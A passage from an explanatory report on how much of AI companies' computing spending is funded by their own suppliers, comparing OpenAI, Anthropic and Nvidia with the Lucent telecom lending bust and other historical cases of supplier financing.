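- Supplier-funded share = money from suppliers ÷ spending on computing = 4 ÷ 20 = 20%.
- Share earned from customers = money from customers ÷ spending on computing = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%.

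Customers have so far covered 40% of the lab's spending. Investors with nothing to sell to the lab cover another 40%, and suppliers cover the remaining 20%. Critics sometimes count both investor and supplier money as circular, which puts the circular share at 60% instead of 20%. Defenders can make the opposite mistake of treating all the money that doesn't come from suppliers as demand from end users, although half of it comes from investors.

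The difference matters most if funding stops. If only the suppliers withdraw and nobody replaces them, the lab has to cut its computing budget from $20 billion to $16 billion. If every investor withdraws, it has to cut the budget to $8 billion. The supplier-funded share is a poor measure of the second risk, because the lab could have no supplier money and still depend on investors for most of its spending.

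Both shares are less exact than the example suggests because money from different sources goes into the same bank account. Suppose the lab also spends $5 billion on salaries and other costs, and raises another $5 billion from outside investors to cover them. Suppliers then fund 16% of its total spending and customers fund 32%. From the same accounts, an analyst can put the suppliers' share at 20% or 16%, depending on whether the analyst assumes that suppliers' money pays only for computing.

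"Earned from customers" can also overstate end demand. A start-up that buys access to a lab's model may itself have raised money from a chipmaker or cloud company. If $1 billion of the lab's $8 billion came from start-ups spending suppliers' money, end demand would pay for 35% of the lab's computing rather than 40%. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge", which applies to AI labs' sales as well as chip sales.

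### OpenAI and Anthropic

Lee cites people close to OpenAI who put its annualized revenue at close to $70 billion in late September 2026. Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?* reports that Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, and that its amended share-sale filing listed $895 billion in computing commitments. About half of those commitments fall due before the end of 2030.

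The table applies the two shares to each lab's bills through 2030. The OpenAI figures use the roughly $600 billion in computing spending that the company reportedly told investors to expect, treated here as a five-year total. The Anthropic figures cover the four and a quarter years from October 2026. The revenue rows show what happens if sales stop growing and the labs spend all their revenue on computing.

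| | Example lab | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | $20 billion | $600 billion | About $450 billion |
| Suppliers' announced investments | $4 billion | Up to $80 billion | Up to $40 billion |
| Supplier-funded share | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| Revenue at the current rate | $8 billion | $350 billion | $289 billion |
| Share covered by that revenue | 40% | 58% | 64% |

OpenAI's $80 billion came from Nvidia and Amazon in the February 2026 round. SoftBank is mainly an investor, but it could also be counted as a supplier because it backs the developer that will be OpenAI's landlord in Ohio. Including its $30 billion from that round raises OpenAI's supplier-funded share to 18%. AMD's warrants would be worth another $96 billion if they all vested and AMD's stock reached $600, which would raise the supplier-funded share to 34%. A reasonable range for OpenAI is therefore about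 13% to 34%, and the upper end depends heavily on AMD's stock price.

Anthropic's $40 billion covers new investments that Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to make from November 2025 onward. It excludes money Anthropic had already received and any further investment from Google. The true share is higher if Google has added much to the $3 billion it had invested by early 2025. Both labs will probably also raise more money from suppliers before 2030.

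The revenue figures probably understate what customers will pay. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 70% in the third quarter, and Anthropic took in more in its latest quarter than in the first half of 2026. To match the computing bills due by 2030, Anthropic needs revenue to average about $106 billion a year, roughly 55% above its current rate. If its revenue keeps growing at the recent pace, it would pass that level soon. But it also has to pay staff and other costs, and about half of the $895 billion in computing bills falls due after 2030.

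Parekh found that Anthropic's quarterly revenue already exceeded its computing costs, so customers now pay enough to cover all the computing it uses. The 64% in the table is lower because Anthropic has committed to a much larger supply for later years. Its current accounts therefore understate its need for investors, although its commitments alone could make it look close to insolvency.

Francis cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the industry as a whole will need $6 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2031 to sustain the build-out. Bain expects today's uses of AI to bring in only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, or 20% to 30% of that. These percentages deserve little confidence, because products that don't exist yet are very hard to forecast. Still, the estimate shows why the spending can be risky even if suppliers fund only a small share of it.

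### How far the labs' weakness reaches

The labs' finances matter more to some suppliers than to others. In July 2026, Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion in work that customers had contracted for but Oracle had not yet delivered. OpenAI accounted for about half of it, an amount equal to more than four and a half years of OpenAI's revenue at the September rate.

A supplier's dependence on a funding source is roughly a lab's share of the supplier's orders multiplied by the share of the lab's spending that comes from that source. If the 13% for OpenAI applies evenly to all its computing bills, money from Nvidia and Amazon supports about 6% or 7% of Oracle's backlog. OpenAI would have to pay for another 14% or so out of revenue growth or new investment. Part of Oracle's order book therefore depends on money invested by other suppliers.

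Nvidia is less exposed through the labs, which it expects to provide about a quarter of its business next year. If all labs resembled OpenAI, supplier money spent through them would pay for about 3% of Nvidia's sales, and revenue growth or new investment would have to pay for about 7%. These figures are only illustrative, because labs differ and some of Nvidia's other customers also depend on its support.

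Outsiders know some of the labs' commitments to the other cloud companies but can't easily turn them into shares of AI revenue. The commitments to Microsoft and Amazon are spread over years, so they are a poor guide to how much of this year's AI revenue comes from the labs. One lab can account for a modest share of a company's current sales and a very large share of its future orders, so it is risky to estimate either share from the other.

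Nvidia's cash flows provide a separate check. The difference between its six-month and nine-month totals implies that it spent about $16 billion on other companies' shares in the third quarter of its financial year, when its revenue was $115.8 billion. Even if the recipients had immediately spent all of that money on Nvidia's chips, it would have paid for only about 14% of Nvidia's sales. The real share was almost certainly lower, because some recipients are Nvidia's suppliers, and labs' spending also covers electricity, buildings and cloud companies' profits. Recipients may also have been spending money from earlier investments, but Nvidia invested much less in earlier years.

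Most AI spending not funded by suppliers comes from hyperscalers' own cash and from lenders. Fan Zhijing (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, notes the Fed's view that hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, nearly 12 times what Nvidia had spent on shares in the previous nine months.

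But a supplier can make a purchase possible without paying for it. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $1 billion from the chipmaker and $9 billion from lenders, who agree only because the chipmaker has promised to rent any unused capacity. The chipmaker funds 10% of the purchase, but the purchase would not happen without the chipmaker. The Fed describes a similar pattern, in which chipmakers guarantee the residual value of chips used as collateral and often also buy shares in the borrower. This is the main reason to think the cash measures understate suppliers' influence. Nobody outside the companies can say by how much, because that depends on what lenders would have done without the support.

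### What the accounts show

Accounting rules are meant to stop a company from inflating its sales by paying its customers. Under the main US and international revenue standards, ASC 606 and IFRS 15, a seller must subtract such payments from its revenue unless it receives something distinct in return. If what it receives is worth less than it paid, it must subtract the difference.

Suppose a chipmaker sells a lab $6 billion of chips and pays $10 billion for new shares in the lab. If the shares are worth $10 billion, the chipmaker has made an ordinary investment and reports the full $6 billion of revenue. If they are worth only $9 billion, the extra $1 billion is in effect a discount on the chips, so the chipmaker should report only $5 billion of revenue.

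The rule works well for rebates but less well for shares in private companies. These shares are usually valued using the price from the latest funding round, which the supplier may have helped to set. An auditor can compare what the supplier paid with what independent investors paid on the same terms. This check is useful, but it can't show whether all the investors valued the shares correctly. It also doesn't address the more common worry that a customer could afford the chips only because it sold the shares.

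The three-company loop is even harder to account for, because the chipmaker pays the lab but the cloud company buys the chips. The accounting rules also cover a seller's payments to businesses that buy its products from its customers. But a lab that rents computing power doesn't buy the chips, so accountants have to judge whether the two transactions are connected.

Accounting rules treat warrants more strictly. A seller that gives a customer warrants as a reward for buying generally has to deduct their value from revenue as the purchases occur. This applies to deals such as AMD's with OpenAI. The cloud company Akamai made a similar offer in September 2026, when Anthropic signed an $11.6 billion contract and received the right to buy up to about 5% of Akamai's shares. The deduction is normally based on the warrants' value on the day they are granted, so if the share price later soars, the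 customer gains much more than the seller deducted.

A company's balance sheet can leave out some of its commitments. A company normally records a lease as a liability when the lease starts, and an order for chips when the chips arrive. A guarantor may record the estimated cost of its promise, but not the maximum it could have to pay. Meta has recorded no liability for its Louisiana guarantee because it considers payment unlikely. That judgment is legitimate, but a market-wide downturn would prove many companies' similar judgments wrong at once.

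### What is missing

Lee points out that Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of its revenue comes from customers it has funded or guaranteed. This is probably the most useful missing number. With it, investors could see whether sales to those customers were growing faster than sales to others, and whether their orders fell when Nvidia stopped investing.

Existing disclosure rules don't fill the gap. US companies have to report when a single customer provides at least 10% of revenue, but this covers direct buyers, so a lab that uses Nvidia's chips through a cloud company need not appear. Companies also have to disclose important dealings with related parties, which generally include businesses over which they have significant influence. Accountants usually presume such influence when a company holds at least 20% of the voting shares. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI is above that level, but Nvidia's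 $30 billion investment bought a much smaller share.

According to Quartz (2026), BIS's annual report warns that companies in these deals might pledge the same asset several times. A lender with a claim on a batch of chips may not know that another lender has one too. Fed governor Michael Barr has said that such opacity can make a sell-off worse, because investors find it "hard to know where risk resides".

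*AI: Mapping Circularity*, an October 2025 note to investors, called for fuller disclosure of how suppliers fund customers and share revenue with them. Nvidia has since improved its disclosure by publishing the limits and main triggers of its largest guarantee. To estimate properly how much AI spending suppliers fund, investors would also need each lab's annual computing bill, the cash it received from each supplier, and the purchases that depended on a guarantee.

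## What happened when telecom equipment makers financed their customers?

Between 1996 and 2000, Lucent, Nortel and other telecom equipment makers promised billions of dollars of credit to young phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. By 2002 many of those customers were bankrupt, and Lucent's annual revenue had fallen by more than half. The loans made the bust worse for the suppliers, but they probably didn't cause it, because large established carriers cut their orders too.

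### New carriers and a false growth rate

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local phone companies to let competitors connect to their networks and rent parts of them. The new local carriers had to build networks before they had many customers, so they spent far more than they earned. They covered the gap by selling shares and high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. A carrier that depends on these sales runs out of money soon after investors stop buying.

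Investors kept buying partly because they believed that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, showed that this was wrong, and his paper *Internet growth* put the actual rate at about 100% a year. Networks take years to build, and over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold.

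The claim had been roughly true for a short time. US backbone traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling once a year, but people kept repeating the old rate. Odlyzko's *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traces one version to an April 1998 paper from the US Commerce Department, which cited UUNET, a large internet carrier. In a later message, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about their own network's capacity, not traffic. Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* cites the same claim in Business Week in October 2000 and in a book by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, neither of which gave supporting data.

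Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, calculated that doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by 16 million. That would have been more traffic than even 500 million people could have generated using fast connections around the clock, and most users then had slow dial-up modems. CAIDA says the true figures took about five years to emerge because carriers would not release their data.

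### Suppliers compete to lend

Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was the largest US maker of telecom equipment. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001), explains why it lent to customers. Some would not let a supplier bid for a project unless it arranged long-term financing, and a single project could need more than a billion dollars. A supplier that refused risked losing the order to a rival. Lucent planned to sell the loans to banks and other investors so it could lend again.

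The table shows Lucent's promises to customers in billions of dollars. The 1999 figures come from *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (Redfield, 2001), an accountant's note that quotes Lucent's earlier filings. The last column counts loans customers had drawn and debts Lucent was actually guaranteeing.

| End of September | Loans promised | Guarantees promised | Total | Already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
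| 1999 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 2000 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

People who compare AI with telecom often cite the $8.1 billion Lucent had promised its customers, but in September 2000 customers were using only a quarter of it, and another $2.2 billion was not yet available to them. The last row is more worrying because the amount in use rose by half during the bust, even though Lucent cut its total promises by a third. Lucent also found it harder to sell its loans, so it kept more of the risk. By September 2001 it had set aside $2.1 billion against the $3.0 billion in use, so it expected to lose about 70% of that money.

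Nortel and Cisco committed less to customer financing than Lucent did. Commonly cited totals for around the end of 2000 are $3.1 billion at Nortel, about 10% of a year's revenue, and $2.4 billion at Cisco, about 13%, compared with 28% at Lucent. The Nortel and Cisco totals come from secondary accounts, so they are good only for rough comparisons.

### Winstar and the revenue Lucent shouldn't have booked

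Winstar sold phone and internet service to businesses over rooftop radio links. In October 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, mostly to build a network with Lucent's equipment. As a lender, Lucent needed Winstar to spend carefully, but it also needed Winstar to buy equipment before each quarter ended.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described one result in a lawsuit against Lucent. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2005), Lucent was short of revenue in September 2000, the last month of its financial year. It sold Winstar $135 million of software that a Winstar executive had said was worth only about $25 million to his company. Lucent made up the difference in other ways:

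- It gave Winstar a $10 million credit, which it documented properly.
- It promised a $35 million credit toward future purchases.
- It promised another $45 million credit, mainly to pay for a network laboratory.
- It promised lower prices on some equipment.

Lucent's sales team put the last three promises in letters with false October dates to make them look unrelated to the September sale. Lucent then booked $125 million of revenue. All of it was profit, and it made up 26% of Lucent's pre-tax profit for the quarter. After subtracting the three credits, the real price was about $45 million, before counting the cheaper equipment.

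Lucent's sales to distributors involved larger sums. The SEC alleged that Lucent executives orally promised two distributors they could return unsold equipment, while Lucent booked the sales as final. Lucent took back $352 million of this equipment in December 2000.

The SEC alleged that Lucent had improperly booked a total of $1.148 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, including $511 million that it booked too early and $637 million that it should not have booked that year at all. Lucent agreed to pay a $25 million penalty when the SEC (2004) first announced the charges.

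The improper revenue was only about 4% of Lucent's sales, and much of it had nothing to do with customer loans. The fraud mattered mainly because moving revenue between quarters made a sharp slowdown in Lucent's sales growth harder to see. Ordinary vendor financing doesn't require fraud, but the same pressure to report sales probably encouraged both.

Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. It blamed Lucent for refusing to advance more money and sued for $10 billion. The courts eventually ordered Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed. They found that Lucent had used its power over Winstar to make it buy equipment it did not yet need. This finding is stronger evidence of artificial demand than the size of the loans, because it concerns what Winstar would have bought without Lucent's pressure.

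### Capacity swaps at Global Crossing and Qwest

Global Crossing and Qwest were carriers with long-distance fiber networks. They and several other carriers sold each other long-term rights to use capacity, often in the same quarter and for similar sums. These deals were much closer to the round-tripping that Smith distinguishes from vendor finance.

Suppose two carriers each pay the other $100 million for 20 years' use of a cable. Neither gains any cash. If each books the whole sale at once but spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each reports $100 million of revenue, $5 million of expense and a $95 million profit in the first year, ignoring what it cost to build the cables. Each must also report $5 million of expense in each of the next 19 years, so both need new and larger swaps to keep profits growing.

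Qwest booked much of this revenue immediately. Global Crossing spread it over the contract in its official accounts, but included the upfront cash in other measures it promoted to investors. Some swaps gave a carrier a route it needed, while others gave it capacity it had little prospect of using. In either case, the carrier could report revenue before any end user paid for the capacity. In 2004 the SEC alleged that Qwest had improperly booked more than $3.8 billion of revenue, much of it from one-time sales of capacity and equipment. Qwest paid $250 million to settle.

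The swaps also hid falling demand from other customers. When carriers reported strong sales of capacity, equipment makers had reason to expect more orders and to keep lending.

### The order of events

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1996 | The Telecommunications Act opens local phone markets |
| October 1998 | Lucent agrees to lend Winstar up to $2 billion |
| September 1999 | Lucent's promises to customers reach $7.5 billion |
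| January 2000 | Lucent blames some order delays on customers' trouble getting finance |
| March 2000 | The Nasdaq share index peaks; over the following months, new carriers struggle to sell shares and bonds |
| September 2000 | Lucent's promises stand at $8.1 billion |
| November 2000 | ICG, a new carrier that used Lucent's equipment, files for bankruptcy |
| October to December 2000 | Lucent's quarterly revenue falls 26% from a year earlier |
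| April and May 2001 | Winstar and One.Tel, an Australian carrier, fail owing money to Lucent |
| August 2001 | Lucent's credit rating is well below investment grade |
| January 2002 | Global Crossing files for bankruptcy |
| July 2002 | WorldCom, UUNET's owner, files for bankruptcy |
| September 2002 | Lucent ends a year in which its revenue was $12.3 billion, down from $27.0 billion in 1999 |

Lending rose first, then credit tightened, then orders fell, and most of the large failures came last. A carrier that can't raise money stops ordering equipment at once, but it can survive for months on its remaining cash. Suppliers' sales were therefore an earlier sign of trouble than bankruptcies, and credit conditions were an even earlier one. Computerworld's *Lucent Profits Miss Lowered Analyst Estimates* reported the January 2000 comment about customers' finance two months before the Nasdaq peak.

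Lucent's early warnings are hard to interpret, though, because the company was late to sell a fast optical product that its rivals already had. The October profit warning covered in CNNfn's *Lucent warns on 4Q* (2000) was its third of the year. Nortel's sales were still growing strongly, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that Lucent was losing to a competitor.

The fall was also fast. When Lucent published its annual results that October, it expected revenue in the next quarter to be about 7% lower than a year earlier, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Lucent Technologies Reports Results for Fourth Fiscal Quarter*. Revenue actually fell 26%. Lucent misjudged a quarter that was already under way, even though it was a major supplier to most of the industry and its staff reviewed borrowers' finances at least once a year.

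### Did the lending cause the bust?

The best evidence is Lucent's breakdown of its lost sales. Between its 2000 and 2001 financial years, US revenue fell by $6.1 billion. Lucent attributed about half of this to lower spending by its largest customers, such as AT&T and Verizon, which had their own cash and good access to lenders. AT&T alone spent $1.7 billion less. Lucent attributed most of the rest to the collapse of the new local carriers. Revenue outside the US fell by another $1.6 billion, mainly because a large Saudi project was ending. The new local carriers therefore account for at most about 40% of the total decline, and many of them had borrowed mainly from bondholders.

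A comparison of the suppliers also suggests that lending was not the main cause of their falling sales. Nortel had promised much less credit than Lucent relative to its size, but its revenue fell further, from about $30 billion in 2000 to under $11 billion in 2002. Cisco's sales fell 30% in a single quarter in early 2001. If supplier credit had been the main cause, Lucent should have done much worse than the other two. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it covers only three companies and they sold different products.

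Bad loans made up a small share of Lucent's losses in 2001. It set aside $2.2 billion that year for bad debts and customer financing, up from $505 million in 2000 and $66 million in 1999, but its operating loss was $19.0 billion. It wrote off more on a single acquisition, the optical start-up Chromatis, than on all its customers' debts.

Lending could still have mattered more than these figures show. A large credit line from Lucent made a new carrier look safer to bond investors, so a dollar of supplier credit may have brought in several dollars from others. The new carriers' building also pressured established carriers to upgrade their networks, so the lending may have indirectly caused some of AT&T's and Verizon's spending, though nobody can say how much.

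There is better evidence that lending deepened the fall. Lucent became stricter about whom it would finance just as its customers lost access to other funding. InternetNews' *10000 jobs cut at lucent* quotes Lucent's finance chief listing the stricter lending among the reasons for the 26% drop in revenue. Lucent's financing had kept sales up during the boom, so withdrawing it reduced them further in the bust. Lucent also had to arrange $6.5 billion of bank credit for itself in February 2001, and its falling credit rating left it less able to help customers that might have survived.

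The telecom bust probably happened mainly because carriers built far more capacity than traffic justified, and many of them depended on investors to pay for it. Supplier lending added to both problems and concentrated some of the losses in the suppliers. Without it, the boom would probably have been smaller and the bust somewhat milder.

### What an observer could have known in 1999

Most of the important facts were public. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had published their lower estimate of traffic growth in October 1998. Lucent's annual report for 1999 disclosed the $7.5 billion of promises, equal to about a fifth of its revenue as first reported. Lucent's continuing businesses made a profit of $2.4 billion in 1999, but their operations used $1.6 billion of cash, partly because customers were slow to pay. Those two figures are later restatements that leave out businesses Lucent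 had sold or planned to spin off, so an investor in 1999 would have seen somewhat different numbers.

An investor who worried about this lending in early 1999 would have been right about the problem but more than a year early. Lucent's revenue grew 27% in its 1999 financial year, and its shares reached $84 that December. The amount of lending did not help predict when the boom would end, since Lucent's promises grew only 8% over the following year. But loans fell slightly while guarantees more than tripled, which may mean that customers were finding it harder to borrow on their own.

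People could read the disclosures without understanding them. On January 2, 2001, with Lucent's shares at about $13, Redfield quoted the loan commitments for both years and commented, "First glance, things look okay here." He rated the shares a strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk, with a five-year target of $43. Within six months they had traded as low as $5.04. His judgment wasn't foolish given the numbers he had, since the commitments had barely grown and equity (assets minus liabilities) had risen much faster than debt. But much of that equity came from shares Lucent had issued to buy companies such as Chromatis, and most of it disappeared when Lucent wrote off those acquisitions.

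### Lucent in 2000 and Nvidia in 2026

The same ratios can be calculated for Nvidia, with some difficulty. Nvidia's revenue was $302.9 billion in the four quarters to July 2026. The table compares that revenue with Nvidia's promises that could support customers, including the August guarantees for Ohio, and then adds the shares it held in other companies.

| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, July 2026: promises only | Nvidia, July 2026: promises and shares held |
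|---|---|---|---|
| Support for customers | $8.1 billion | Up to $190 billion | Up to $283 billion |
| Support ÷ annual revenue | 28% | Up to 63% | Up to 94% |
| Support ÷ annual operating cash flow | No meaningful ratio: cash flow was −$0.7 billion | About 1.6 | About 2.4 |
| Support ÷ equity | 31% | About 79% | About 118% |

Two of Nvidia's denominators are estimates. The cash flow figure starts with operating profit of $117 billion for the six months to July. Subtracting a fifth for tax, then the $35 billion growth in unpaid customer bills and inventories, leaves $59 billion, an annual rate of $118 billion. This is probably a little low because it ignores Nvidia's own unpaid bills and the staff costs it paid in shares. The equity ratio assumes that equity was three quarters of total assets, which were $320.3 billion on the July balance sheet reproduced by opencapital.sh. Equity can't have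 been more than total assets, so the "promises only" ratio is at least 59%.

Relative to revenue and equity, Nvidia is supporting its customers more heavily than Lucent did, even without counting its shareholdings. This weakens the argument that the telecom comparison fails because Nvidia is so much larger. But Nvidia is in a much stronger position on cash flow. It could cover its maximum promises with less than two years of cash from its operations, if that cash kept coming. Lucent's operations were using cash, so it had to fund its lending by borrowing, issuing shares or selling assets. Even on Lucent's original accounts, which include the businesses it later shed, Redfield's figures imply operating cash flow of only about $0.6 billion, and Lucent's promises would have been more than 13 times that.

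Revenue is an unreliable denominator in a boom because the ratio looks safest just before sales drop. Lucent's $8.1 billion was 28% of its revenue in 2000 but would have been 66% of its revenue in 2002. Nvidia's ratio is currently falling. The $190 billion drops from 63% of revenue to 41% when revenue is annualized from the quarter to October.

Nvidia's customer base is also more concentrated than Lucent's was. Verizon provided about 13% of Lucent's revenue in 2000 and AT&T about 10%, measured before Lucent restated its accounts. Hyperscalers provided $60.1 billion, or 52%, of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But Nvidia's customers pay faster, in about 60 days on average, compared with 114 days for Lucent's in September 2000.

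### What the ratios leave out

The table treats loans, guarantees and shares as equally risky per dollar. Missing a payment to Lucent could force a borrower into bankruptcy, whereas Nvidia's share purchases make a lab less likely to fail. But when a borrower failed, Lucent could recover some assets, such as the mobile network it had built for One.Tel.

The timing also differs, because Lucent's customers could have drawn another $3.9 billion whenever they chose in September 2000, while Nvidia's Ohio guarantees build up only from about 2028. Nvidia's support also depends on the project having its financing, land, power and computing equipment under way, its finance chief explains in Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing on any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments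 as of Oct. 25* (2026). Lucent's experience suggests this is only mildly reassuring, since its provisions for bad debts were also tiny in 1999, and its customers drew most heavily on the financing it had promised after conditions had turned against them.

Nvidia's biggest buyers have large cash flows of their own, as defenders of the AI deals often point out. This greatly reduces the risk that they won't pay their bills, but it is weaker evidence that they will keep ordering. AT&T and Verizon could also afford to keep buying in 2001, but they cut back because they no longer needed so much equipment.

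Probably the most important difference is that telecom carriers built networks for traffic that was years away, while AI labs are renting chips to serve customers who already pay. An observer in 1999 would have learned more from checking how much of the new capacity was carrying traffic than from looking only at Lucent's loans. Current use is less reassuring about the capacity that AI companies have ordered for 2028 and later, because demand for it depends on growth that has not happened yet.

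The ratios also omit what a supplier owes its own suppliers. In 2001, Cisco lost more on excess parts than on loans to customers, and wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in one quarter. By October 2026, Nvidia's supply commitments had risen to $390 billion, more than three years of its cost of sales at its October rate. If orders fell as suddenly as Cisco's did, Nvidia could renegotiate some of those contracts and spread others over time, but the remaining bills could easily exceed its losses from customer defaults.

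## When has supplier financing ended well, and when badly?

Carmakers and aircraft makers have financed their customers for decades, and that lending has mostly gone well. People who compare AI with past booms usually choose telecom, which is famous because it crashed. Comparing the successes with several failures suggests that supplier financing works best when customers have income from outside the boom and lenders can resell the goods. The AI deals meet the first condition fairly well today, but much of their collateral would probably lose value just when suppliers needed to sell it.

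These few hand-picked cases can't show how often supplier financing ends badly, but they are better evidence of how losses arise. Historians mostly record financing that was very large or went badly wrong, and anyone who knows how a case ended can easily find a reason that fits.

### Car loans and GMAC

General Motors (GM) founded General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) in 1919 to lend to its dealers and their customers. By 2001 GMAC had arranged more than $1 trillion of finance for 150 million vehicles, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Unique Treatment of GMAC Under the TARP* (2010), a report on part of the US government's financial rescue program.

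When a dealer ordered cars, GMAC paid GM for them and held them as security. The dealer paid interest every month and repaid the loan on each car within days of selling it. Dealers historically repaid more than 99% of such loans, and most of the losses came from fraud. The short loans also made weak demand visible early, because unsold cars piled up at the dealer within months. With a 20-year data center lease, the parties may not discover that demand is weak for years.

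GMAC nevertheless needed $17.2 billion of government money in 2008 and 2009. It had expanded into home loans in 1985, and its mortgage business lost $13.9 billion over those two years. Its car-lending business lost only $0.2 billion, even though GM went bankrupt in 2009. That figure somewhat understates the loss on car lending, because a change in GMAC's accounts had moved some interest costs out of that business. The change added $1.4 billion to the business's reported profit for 2007. If it added the same amount in each of the next two years, the true loss on car lending was about $3 billion, still less than a quarter of the mortgage loss.

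GM had still become dangerously dependent on GMAC, even though GMAC's car lending was sound. GMAC provided almost all the loans that GM's dealers used to buy the cars they sold, so the US Treasury concluded that GM could not survive without it. GMAC's bad mortgages could therefore have stopped GM's car sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for GMAC/Ally Financial* (2015) recounts how GMAC survived and was renamed Ally Financial.

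### Aircraft

Boeing finances very few airline purchases. At the end of 2025, Boeing (2026) classed two of its 1,026 undelivered 787 orders as customer-financing orders, down from eight of 719 a year earlier, and listed none for its other models. Its $567 billion backlog excludes these orders and those from airlines that have not finished arranging their own financing. Nvidia publishes no comparable breakdown.

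Boeing can lend so little because other lenders are willing to finance its planes. Boeing's *Commercial Aircraft Finance Market Outlook 2026 H1 Update* (2026) describes a "healthy secondary market" in aircraft loans and leases. Boeing has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a lender can repossess a plane and lease it to an airline on another continent.

Aircraft are less safe as collateral when every airline is in trouble, as in 2020. Boeing is protected mainly by how little it lends, but its 2025 figures don't show how much support airlines would want in a slump. Its recent losses have had causes other than lending. The commercial aircraft business lost $7.1 billion in 2025, mostly because of a $4.9 billion charge for delays to the 777X.

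### Electric utilities

General Electric (GE) financed small electric utilities in the 1890s. It organized a company that bought their shares and bonds, then used these securities as collateral to finance purchases of GE's generators, according to SNAC's *Electric Bond and Share Company*, an entry in a database of archival records. The value of the collateral therefore depended on how well GE's own customers did. Many utilities went bankrupt after the panic of 1893, and the securities became almost worthless.

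Demand for electricity did arrive, but too late for many of those utilities. In 1905 GE formed Electric Bond and Share to try to recover something from the securities it still held. The new company came to control more than 100 power, gas and street railway companies with about $650 million of capital, Time reported. Companies it financed had to buy their electrical equipment from GE, much as the Ohio campus must use Nvidia's. By the 1920s Electric Bond and Share controlled about a tenth of US electricity generation.

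The second attempt worked well for GE, which distributed its stake to its shareholders in the mid-1920s. Anyone still holding the distributed shares after 1929 did badly, because utility holding companies had borrowed heavily against businesses that were themselves in debt. Suppose a utility is worth $100 million and owes $50 million. A holding company that owns all its shares and has borrowed $40 million against them has $10 million of equity. If the utility's value falls by 10%, the holding company is worth nothing, even though the utility is still solvent and its customers still pay their bills.

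Congress broke up many of these structures. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 forced Electric Bond and Share to restructure, according to a stock-certificate dealer's history, *Electric Bond and Share Company (General Electric Holding Company) 1939 (EBASCO)*.

### Bitcoin-mining machines

In 2021 and 2022, Bitcoin miners borrowed as much as $4 billion against the specialized computers they use to earn new coins. The biggest lenders included New York Digital Investment Group (NYDIG), Celsius and BlockFi, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These loans are a useful test of computer hardware as collateral, though they were not circular financing, because the lenders were mostly crypto firms rather than makers of the machines.

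Lending looked safe at first because miners' profit margins were as high as 90%. Hashrate Index, a mining-data site, modeled an 18-month loan at 15% interest for 75% of a machine's price. A miner who bought $10 million of machines on those terms would pay about $468,000 every month. After June 2022, mining income no longer covered the payments on such loans.

A miner who defaulted after six payments would still owe about $5.2 million. According to The Block's *Almost $4 billion in Bitcoin miner loans coming under stress, Bloomberg says*, many machines had halved in value along with bitcoin by mid-2022. The lender could then recover at most $5 million. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the price of new models eventually fell by 85%, which would leave only $1.5 million. Lenders could sell the machines to other miners, but those miners also depended on the price of bitcoin.

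Lenders' recoveries varied. Bloomberg News' *Bankrupt Crypto Firm Sends 27,403 Mining Machines to Lender NYDIG* (2023) reports that NYDIG settled a $38.6 million loan to the bankrupt miner Core Scientific by taking 27,403 machines worth about $25 million, or 65% of the debt. American Banker's *Crypto lenders morph into miners as repossessed rigs pile up* describes how NYDIG had already accepted about 26,200 machines from Stronghold Digital Mining in place of $67 million it was owed. Some lenders ended up mining bitcoin themselves because the machines were worth so little to anyone else.

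### Three British railway booms

Britain had three large railway booms in the nineteenth century, which makes it possible to compare different ways of funding the same technology.

Individual investors provided almost all the money for railways in the 1840s (Odlyzko 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). They paid a deposit on each share and had to pay the rest when the company asked for it. Share prices peaked in 1845, but investment kept rising until 1847, partly because investors were obliged to keep paying.

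The new railway lines attracted too little passenger and freight traffic to justify their cost. Figures in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) imply that total revenue rose by 57% between 1845 and 1850, while the network's length rose by 161%. Construction also cost 50% to 100% more than promoters had promised. Railway shares lost 64% of their value, and supplier financing played almost no part in the bust.

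Suppliers were much more involved in the 1860s (Odlyzko 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*). A new railway company often had no cash, so it paid its building contractor in bonds. The contractor borrowed from a bank against the bonds and used the money to build the line. If the money ran out halfway, the railway company issued more securities, and the bank lent again to protect what it had already lent. A letter to a railway paper described this process in December 1862, more than three years before the London finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866.

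| | 1830s | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
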